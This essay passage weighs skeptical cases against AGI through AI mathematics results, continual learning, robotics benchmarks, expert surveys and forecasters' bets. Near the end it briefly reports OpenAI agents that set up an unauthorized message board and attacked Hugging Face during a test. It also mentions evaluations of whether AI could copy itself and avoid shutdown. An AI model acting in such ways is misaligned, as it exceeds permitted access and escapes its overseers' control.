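One of the manuscripts proves the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. The conjecture concerns long lists of simple equations, each linking two unknowns. It holds that even when some choice of values satisfies 99% of the equations, finding values that satisfy just 1% is NP-hard. Proofs of this kind use codes, which are ways of writing out an answer so that a checker can catch errors by reading only a few symbols. Earlier attempts relied on two known codes and got stuck on the limitations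 of both. The AI found a different one. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, called the construction completely new. She describes the code as "Hadamard with a noise test" in the abstract of her lecture on the proof, which Aaronson reproduces in *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (2026).

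The Hadamard code is one of the two old ones, so a skeptic could call this a clever modification, but so are most human inventions. The mathematics is a problem for Marcus's claim whether or not a new construction in complexity theory lies outside the training distribution. If it does, a network has succeeded outside that distribution. If it lies inside, because the training text contained the old codes and many proofs, then the distribution extends to unsolved problems, and being confined to it isn't much of a limit.

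Skeptics can reply that mathematicians were already closing in on the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations for flowing fluids, when an OpenAI model solved it in September. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quotes several who had learned almost nothing from the 166-page proof. Skeptics can also point to the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic developed with Claude over six weeks and which is 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. According to Not Boring's *Weekly Dose of Optimism #221*, no human can read it yet, and one number theorist remarked that it basically contains all the number theory of the last 50 years. Mathematicians have good reason to be unhappy about this, but it doesn't cast doubt on AI's ability to solve new problems, and not every result came from combining known methods.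 In Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence*, the computer scientist Amnon Shashua says that no human mathematician would have thought of the tools Claude used to prove VP ≠ VNP, a problem about the limits of computation that had been open since 1979.

The low success rate of OpenAI's model is also weak evidence for the skeptics' case. If each group of manuscripts counts as one problem, the model solved about one in eleven, and no mathematician could solve that share of 4,000 open problems in a lifetime.

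A more lasting reply is that mathematics suits reinforcement learning unusually well, because a computer can check proofs. The same model worked across number theory, geometry and complexity theory with little adjustment, which is general by the standards of mathematics. But this is much weaker evidence about fields where a computer can't check the answers.

Some evidence comes from outside mathematics, most of it informal. The business professor Ethan Mollick asked Claude Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny USB keyboard into a game console, a task for which he knew of no public instructions. The model read the code of the two apps that control the keyboard, worked out how to light the keys and read the knob, and wrote six playable games on the first try. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in One Useful Thing, Mollick calls the model "almost" AGI but says it still falls well behind people in important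 parts of many tasks.

### Learning on the job

New employees are often not much use in their first month. They improve by finding out how the boss likes things done, which colleague to ask, and why last year's project failed. A language model doesn't improve this way by default. Developers adjust its weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, and then freeze them, so they stay the same however long the model is used.

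In *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes the argument with an analogy. A teacher lets a student try the saxophone once, sends them away at the first mistake, and writes down what went wrong for the next student, who has never touched a saxophone. Nobody would learn to play this way, however good the notes got.

*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025) also compares how fast AI and people learn. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game *StarCraft II*, played itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years to reach the top level. Someone who played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have 23 years of practice, so AlphaStar needed more than 2,500 times as much. Top players also suspected that they could learn to beat AlphaStar by studying its habits, while it could not study theirs. Many jobs lack the data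 needed to make up for slow learning. Psychotherapy sessions, for instance, are almost never recorded because they are private.

Another question in the essay is why no language model has ever produced a correct and novel idea in any academic field. That was a fair question in November 2025, but language models have produced hundreds of such ideas since.

The comparison with AlphaStar is also outdated. AlphaStar could learn only by changing its weights, but a language model can also learn from the text in its context. Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games in fewer actions than most people need, with its weights frozen. A model with frozen weights can therefore learn quickly, but it loses what it learned once the text is gone from its context.

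Developers get around this by having models write notes to themselves, but this loses a lot of information. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score fell from almost 100% to 62.7% when it could carry over only the notes it had chosen to write.

The obvious remedy is to keep training the model while it works, which researchers call continual learning. But the same weights store everything the model has learned, so changing them to add something new tends to damage what was there before. Jessy Lin and colleagues measured this in 2025 by teaching a model new facts and then testing it on old questions. Ordinary retraining cut its score on the old questions by 89%. When they changed only the few memory slots most relevant to the new facts, the score fell by 11%.

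In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), Idan Shenfeld and colleagues had a model answer questions while shown a worked demonstration, then trained it to give the same answers without one. Because the model was imitating itself, the training disturbed less of what it already knew, and a single model learned several skills in a row without getting worse at the earlier ones. Neither method is specific to a domain. But learning a few skills in a row falls far short of learning on the job for a year in an office, and Hassabis still counts continual learning as unsolved.

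In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. When staff graded the work by hand against that standard, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

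This is strong evidence that benchmarks overstate the models' abilities, but weaker evidence for the argument about frozen weights, because settling for a first attempt reflects poor judgment rather than a lack of memory. A more direct test would keep a model in one job for a month and compare its work in the first week with its work in the last.

Freelance work helps to separate the two explanations, since a freelancer usually starts without inside knowledge of the client either. The Remote Labor Index measures how often human judges rate an AI's work at least as good as a professional's on 240 real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the best score rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in eight months. Fable 5, a June 2026 model that Anthropic has since replaced, set that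 record, but it still failed on about five projects in six, even though they required little on-the-job experience. Much of what looks like an inability to learn on the job may therefore be a lack of the skills needed to do the work at all. General models are quickly improving at such work, but whether they can get better at a job by doing it remains mostly untested.

### The physical world

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could already play checkers and do well on intelligence tests, but could not match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. This contrast became known as Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to perception and movement having evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought had had very little time to evolve.

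This has held up well as a prediction about the order in which machines would acquire abilities. AI systems can now solve some hard mathematical problems, yet Brooks could still write that nobody had demonstrated a robot able to find its way around almost any American home. But this order doesn't show that machines will never acquire the harder abilities. If evolution needed a long time to produce good hands and eyes, it follows only that engineers may need longer too.

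LeCun attributes the problem to data. By his estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, with the eyes sending the brain some 2 million bytes a second. The total is roughly $10^{14}$ bytes, about as much as all the text in the largest training sets. He concludes that nobody will reach human-level AI by training on text alone, and in July 2026 he was still saying that robots fall short of cats. The byte count is weaker evidence than it seems, because one moment of vision is nearly identical to the next and most of those bytes contain nothing new. People who are blind from birth also still learn how objects behave. Brooks is concerned more specifically with touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, and there is no collection of touch data comparable to the internet.

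Robots also learn slowly because physical practice takes time. A model can attempt a proof thousands of times overnight, but when a robot drops a glass, someone has to clean up before it can try again. Simulators help to the extent that they behave like the real world.

Even so, in November 2026 Google DeepMind announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This was a proof of concept, and failing one attempt in 25 would be poor for most human workers. A production line is also a bit like the runway in McCarthy's example, because people have arranged it so that the same parts turn up in much the same way. DeepMind's approach is partly general and partly specific, since it starts from the general Gemini model and adds training on robots.

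The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis came closer to a pure test of generality in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026). It had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

Anthropic's results on RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-arm robot, are harder for skeptics to explain. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1 and 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. The two Fable models are only about ten weeks apart. Fable 5.2 also beat most of the AI systems built specifically to control robots. Zvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes the company as claiming gains even on tasks the model had never explicitly trained for, though it may have practiced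 a lot on similar ones. If general models go on to overtake specialized ones in robotics, they will repeat what happened in translation, but from much further behind. In Anthropic's video, a robot controlled by Fable 5.2 unscrews a bottle cap, which is still some way from tidying a stranger's kitchen.

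## How forecasters have treated the skeptical case

Skeptical arguments seldom include dates, but forecasters have to give dates and probabilities. Most forecasters treat the skeptical case as a reason to expect AGI later, rather than a reason to think it may never come.

### Surveys of AI researchers

For more than fifty years, researchers have asked experts when human-level AI will arrive. According to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), most respondents to a 1973 survey by Donald Michie thought that something like human-level machine intelligence was at least 50 years away. They were correct that it would not arrive before 2023.

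Later surveys mostly asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), but its definition changed over time. The dates below are the years by which respondents, taken together, saw a 50% chance of HLMI.

| Survey | Answers | What machines must be able to do | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2013 | 170 | Most human professions, as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 |
| 2016 | 352 | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 |
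| 2019 | 296 | Every or almost every task that people can do now | 2060 |
| 2022 | 738 | Same as 2016 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 1,714 | Same as 2016 | 2047 |

The earliest results in the table come from Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Their sample leaned toward enthusiasts. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) notes that only 29 of the 170 respondents were among the hundred most cited AI authors, while 72 had attended a conference on AGI. The later surveys went to people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) covers the 2019 survey, and Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts ran the other three with colleagues.

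*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 results. Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and to consider what would be feasible rather than what people would adopt. The combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance by 2027. The date for a 50% chance was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, and ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. According to Sarma and colleagues, the 2023 survey was still the most recent large one in early 2026, and it predates nearly all the progress with reasoning models.

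Grace and colleagues also asked some respondents when every *occupation* would be fully automatable. Their 50% date was 2116, 69 years after the date for HLMI, although a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every job. Sarma and colleagues explain the later date by saying that full automation also requires economic deployment, but Grace and colleagues had told both groups to ignore adoption. More likely, people who imagine replacing a surgeon think of obstacles that don't occur to them when they read "every task". Because the dates move by decades with the wording, they are impressions, and skeptics and optimists who cite one should say which question was asked.

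Few surveys have let respondents answer "never". In Müller and Bostrom's, which did, 7 of the 170 respondents (4.1%) said the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would never reach 50%, and 28 (16.5%) said it would never reach 90%. The second figure includes anyone who thought the chance could reach 80% but no higher. The largest share of "never" answers comes from a 2016 survey by the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who wrote to 193 Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Of the 80 who replied, 20 (25%) said never. But Etzioni had asked about superintelligence, defined as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, so some of those 20 may have thought AGI possible.

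The AI Impacts surveys can't show how many researchers think high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is impossible. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to the answers, a smooth curve that always approaches 100% eventually. As a result, a respondent who sees a one-in-five chance that HLMI is impossible looks the same as one who expects it very late.

### Whether scaling would be enough

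The best survey evidence for skepticism about current methods comes from a 2025 AAAI panel report on the future of AI research. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* gives the sample as 475 people, 67% of them academics and 19% from companies. Of the respondents, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. More than 60% thought that a system with human-like reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic, a result The Decoder also covers in *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

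This result matches Marcus's view about methods, but it doesn't show when respondents expected AGI. It's also unclear what respondents counted as a current approach. Reasoning models were only months old when the report came out in March 2025, so some respondents may have been thinking only of bigger networks and more text.

### Panels and markets

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit that studies how to improve predictions, regularly surveys a panel of experts about AI. Sarma and colleagues report its first results, from November 2025. The median expert expected AI's effects by 2040 to be comparable to those of a "technology of the century". The experts disagreed widely about whether AI would by 2040 solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. A quarter put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter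 at 30% or less.

AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem ten months later, and the Riemann hypothesis followed in November 2026. One event can't prove a 30% forecast wrong, but those experts had allowed 15 years for it. Other forecasters did no better. Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected it in 2035.

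On Metaculus, a website that combines the predictions of many volunteers, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. This is earlier than the surveys' date partly because Metaculus needs a question that somebody can settle. Sarma and colleagues note that the resulting criteria set a lower bar than many definitions of AGI.

The newest overview, 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), reviews seven pieces of evidence from the year and finds them less decisive than they first look. It names four unresolved disagreements between people who expect AGI soon and people who don't. One is about the gap between clean tasks, which have a clear goal and a checkable answer, and messy ones. Researchers have tried to measure this gap by having AI systems run simulated vending machines, organize live events, and manage a real café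 and shop, with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Drawing the boundary between clean and messy tasks makes the claim that AI will stay domain-specific more defensible than older versions, which drew it between subjects such as chess and law.

### Skeptics and worriers in the same study

In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute published a study of 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something about as bad, by 2100. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance at 20%. The skeptical group, mostly "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record on short-term questions), put it at 0.12%. The two groups spent eight weeks reading, arguing and writing down what would change their minds, and neither moved much toward the other.

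The skeptics and the concerned group both gave roughly a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important kinds of thinking, so the skeptics also expected AGI. The groups disagreed about what would happen next, with the skeptics expecting slower change and time for people to respond. Their estimates of the chance that AI would do humanity severe harm within a thousand years were close, at 30% for the skeptics and 40% for the concerned group.

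FRI also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even that answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap, so the disagreement depends very little on what anyone can observe soon.

Sarma and colleagues sort the wider debate into three disputed questions, in a report whose text language models mostly drafted:

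- *Capability:* will more data and computing power, applied to current designs, be enough for AGI?
- *Diffusion:* how quickly would AGI change the economy? Electricity took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing, while ChatGPT had 100 million users in two months.
- *Takeoff:* once AI matches people at the main cognitive tasks, how quickly will it improve further?

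Only the capability question bears on whether AI will stay domain-specific. Sarma and colleagues would settle it by watching how well models that cost $10 billion or more to train handle unfamiliar problems, causal reasoning and long tasks. They also describe a strong version of the skeptical answer, which holds that current systems can neither reach AGI nor invent a design that would. This version has become harder to defend since AI began producing new mathematical constructions, though inventing a construction in complexity theory is different from inventing a new kind of AI.

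Impossibility is missing from their map of positions. The most skeptical one they describe has AGI arriving in the 2050s or later.

### How past predictions turned out

In a 2014 paper, Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh examined five famous claims about AI, including Dreyfus's. They judged that he had been largely right about the AI of 1965, when most people in the field were confidently wrong, and that his understanding of people had helped him see something about machines that the programmers had missed. That is a fair verdict on his diagnosis, but his claim that no digital computer would ever use natural language proved much less accurate.

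The researchers were harder on optimists than on skeptics. In the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name, the organizers expected significant progress on problems such as language and abstraction in a single summer. The researchers had volunteers grade the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2009, and the volunteers found fewer than half of them true or mostly true. Kurzweil had graded a similar list himself and given it 86%.

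Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they make the forecast. Sarma and colleagues caution that the dataset behind this finding was small. The large surveys don't fit the pattern well, since respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 45 years in 2016, 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023.

Optimistic predictions about AI have repeatedly missed their deadlines. In 1965 Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions, and by September 2026 it listed five as settled, with one success and four failures. The success was a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The failures included Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists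 and Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The ledger covers only high-profile predictions, so its results don't show how accurate forecasters are in general.

Some of these predictions failed only on timing. *2025 in AI predictions* marks as false Aidan McLau's forecast that an OpenAI reasoning model would probably solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. An OpenAI model solved one nine months after the deadline. *AI will reach superhuman ability across digital tasks by 2027* (Raj, 2026) reports a new deadline from Musk, who expects AI to do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027.

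Skeptics have also been wrong, by underestimating AI progress. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter once doubted that machines would match human intelligence in the next couple of centuries, but in 2023 he said that his core beliefs were collapsing. In March 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt gave three-to-one odds that by 2030 AI would not produce, on its own, papers as good as the best few of 2025. He conceded in 2026, as Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* recounts.

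### Brooks's scorecard

On January 1, 2018, the skeptic Rodney Brooks published a long list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and spaceflight, and promised to grade them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that they have held up pretty well and that he was, if anything, a little too optimistic. For example, he had hoped that some laboratory would by now have shown a robot carrying a package from a van into a house, but none has.

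He also did better on AI than people might expect. In 2018 he predicted that the field would agree on a "next big thing" between 2023 and 2027, and he said that papers about it already existed. Language models fit that description, though he admits he had no idea what the next big thing would be. As late as 2023 he was leaning toward a mixture of neural networks and symbolic AI.

Most of Brooks's predictions have the form "no earlier than", which makes them safer than they look, because they fail only if the event comes early. Anyone who had written "no earlier than 2100" next to every item would have a nearly perfect record today. Brooks deserves credit for choosing dates close enough to be risky.

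Brooks's grading is also open to dispute. In 2018 he predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major American city would let passengers choose their pickup and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo sells such rides in several cities. Brooks doesn't count this as a miss, because Waymo's staff can advise the cars remotely, and he files such cases under "hemming and hawing". He has a point about autonomy, since cars blocked intersections during a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025 while they waited for a human to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights. But most passengers would say that Waymo already offers the service he predicted.

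In mid-2026 Brooks graded several predictions before their dates had arrived, including one that no robot able to help elderly people with several physical tasks would be in use before 2028. He is very probably right about that. But his record mostly concerns machines that move through the physical world, so it is weak evidence about whether AI can master many kinds of office work. A fairer test would let a forecaster err in either direction. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) does this in each of five categories by pairing a task that AI had about an 80% chance of managing within the year with a harder one at 20%.

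### Marcus's wagers

When Musk said in 2022 that he expected AGI by 2029, Marcus (2022) offered to bet against it in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*. He set the stake at $100,000, and other people's contributions raised it to $500,000. For Musk to win, AI would have to pass at least three of five tests: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code to an ordinary user's description, and translating mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Musk had not replied when Marcus published his challenge. Marcus notes in *Superhuman AGI is not nigh* that Musk also didn't take up a later offer about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2025. The 2022 bet soon looked risky for Marcus, as forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance by January 2025 that AI would pass at least three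 of the tests before 2030.

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, did accept a harder version of Marcus's bet. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, none of them physical. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and if not, Brundage gives $20,000. At those odds, the bet favors Brundage only if his chance of winning is above 20,000 ÷ 22,000, or 91%. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* put that chance at 17%.

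Three of the ten tasks are to write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, write screenplays worthy of an Oscar, and make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel, all with little or no human involvement. Brundage wins only if AI can do at least eight of the ten, which must include at least one of these three. Very few people could do even one of them. Both men agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, but seven would also be impressive, and Marcus could win the bet even if a system existed that most people would call general.

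The bet is still open, with a year to go. Several of the easier tasks look close or done, such as learning a new video game in a few hours. The judges may have to decide how much human help to allow. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) calls the proof amazing but argues that if AGI had arrived, Claude would not have needed a mathematician to guide it. That standard is too high, because no person had proved the Riemann hypothesis alone either. LeCun made a better objection the same day, quoted in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). He asked why, if superintelligence is here, no car can drive itself everywhere, when most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours.

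Other skeptics prefer to bet on AI's effects rather than its abilities. In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, DeBoer writes that he will believe extreme claims about AI when someone can show him the results now. He offers Alexander, a blogger who expects large changes, a three-year bet. The bet fits what Sarma and colleagues call economic skepticism, which is compatible with AGI arriving soon.

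### Two ways to extrapolate

The economist Robin Hanson has a method that gives much later dates for human-level AI than most. He asked AI researchers with about twenty years in one subfield how far it had moved toward human-level ability in that time. They typically said 5 to 10% of the way, with no sign of acceleration. Hanson therefore expected human-level AI to take two to four centuries at that pace.

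His method has an advantage, since researchers know their own subfields better than they know the future of AI. Grace and colleagues included something similar in their survey, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) lists recent progress as one of three ways they asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

But the method assumes a steady pace, and its estimate depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose a subfield has reached 5% of human ability after 20 years. At a steady pace, it needs another 380 years to reach 100%. If its ability has been doubling every four years, the remaining 20-fold increase takes 4.3 more doublings, or about 17 years. A researcher might report 5% in both cases.

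Asking about one subfield at a time also assumes the skeptics' conclusion, because it treats each domain as reaching human level separately. A translation researcher in 2012 could not have told Hanson that a network trained to predict text would soon dominate that subfield and most neighboring ones. People can misjudge progress even in their own work. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down by 19%, while the programmers believed they had sped up by 20%.

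Trend extrapolation has the opposite bias. Forecasters pick something that has grown steadily, such as training compute or METR's time horizons, and extend the line. This has worked well over short periods. Around the start of 2026, one forecaster's median guess for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and METR reported up to 27 hours in November. But forecasters can't use the line to predict AGI until they decide which point on it counts as AGI. They can also extrapolate only what they can measure, so they have to assume that the rest of human ability will follow, which skeptics deny.

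Models based on computing power have a similar gap. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra used various estimates of the brain's computation to forecast when developers could afford to match it, and arrived at a median of about 2050 for AI that would transform the economy. According to Sarma and colleagues, later analysts who updated the trends in such models got dates around 2030. Estimates of the brain's computation differ by orders of magnitude. The models also assume that matching it would be enough to produce such AI, which nobody has shown and which Landgrebe and Smith would reject however cheap computers become.

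### How to weigh an impossibility argument

A forecaster who takes Landgrebe and Smith seriously but isn't convinced can include their argument with one multiplication:

$$P(\text{AGI by year } t) = P(\text{possible}) \times P(\text{AGI by year } t \mid \text{possible}).$$

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI is impossible. If it is possible, she gives it a 50% chance of arriving by 2035 and a 70% chance by 2045. Her overall forecast should then be 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% for 2035 and 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% for 2045, and it can't exceed 80% for any date.

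| Chance that AGI is impossible | AGI by 2035 | AGI by 2045 | Highest possible forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
| 20% | 40% | 56% | 80% |
| 50% | 25% | 35% | 50% |
| 90% | 5% | 7% | 10% |

A forecaster should base her probability for the argument on its premises. Landgrebe and Smith's argument requires both that AGI depends on emulating the brain and that nobody can ever model the brain. If she gives the first claim a 50% chance, and the second a 40% chance if the first is true, the argument has a 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% chance of succeeding. An argument with many doubtful premises can therefore deserve little weight even if each step sounds strong.

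Doubts about current methods belong in the other half of the formula. Suppose she thinks there is a 40% chance that current methods are enough, and that if they are, AGI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2035. If they aren't, somebody has to find new ones, and the chance falls to 30%. Her overall estimate is then 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 50%, the figure she started with. If she also raised her estimate of impossibility because language models make silly mistakes, she would be counting the same doubt twice.

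Her estimate of the chance that AGI is impossible would also rise as time passed without it. If AGI has not arrived by 2035, the estimate rises from 20% to 0.2 ÷ 0.6, or 33%. If it has not arrived by 2045, the estimate rises to 0.2 ÷ 0.44, or 45%. That is more than double the original figure, but she would still think the impossibility argument more likely wrong than right.

### Whether skepticism makes AI risk a distraction

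Some skeptics conclude that worrying about very powerful AI wastes attention. Daniel Dennett called it an "imprudent pastime", and the philosopher Alfred Nordmann argued that ethical concern is too scarce to spend on unlikely futures. Hanna and Bender urged readers of *Scientific American* in 2023 to focus on the harm AI was already doing, such as wrongful arrests and discrimination.

In a study published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether one worry about AI crowds out another. They showed headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Those who read about catastrophic risks became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The study measured only public opinion, though, and concern about catastrophe may still draw money or researchers' time away from immediate harms.

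The more important reply is that AI doesn't have to be general to be dangerous. In 2022 researchers at a small drug company reported that they had changed a program for designing medicines so that it favored toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours it generated 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX and others that it predicted to be deadlier. Somebody would still have to make the chemicals, but designing them took only a narrow program. Sarma and colleagues make the same point about hacking, biology and persuasion, and note that leading AI companies tie their safety rules to particular dangerous abilities, not to AGI.

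More general AI systems have already caused harm, but this has not settled the argument about AGI. Raj writes that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test in 2026. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up without permission, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

Skepticism affects which dangers deserve the most attention. If AI stays domain-specific, it is less likely to outmaneuver people in science, business and politics at once, but misuse in one domain remains a threat. Marcus is a skeptic, but in the terms of his bet with Brundage he says that he too worries about rapid progress if work on making AI share human values doesn't keep up.

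A person also has to be very sure of the skeptical case to justify ignoring AGI altogether. Based on the numbers in the table, even someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI is impossible should see a 25% chance of it arriving by 2035. Governments prepare for attacks and wars they consider much less likely than that.
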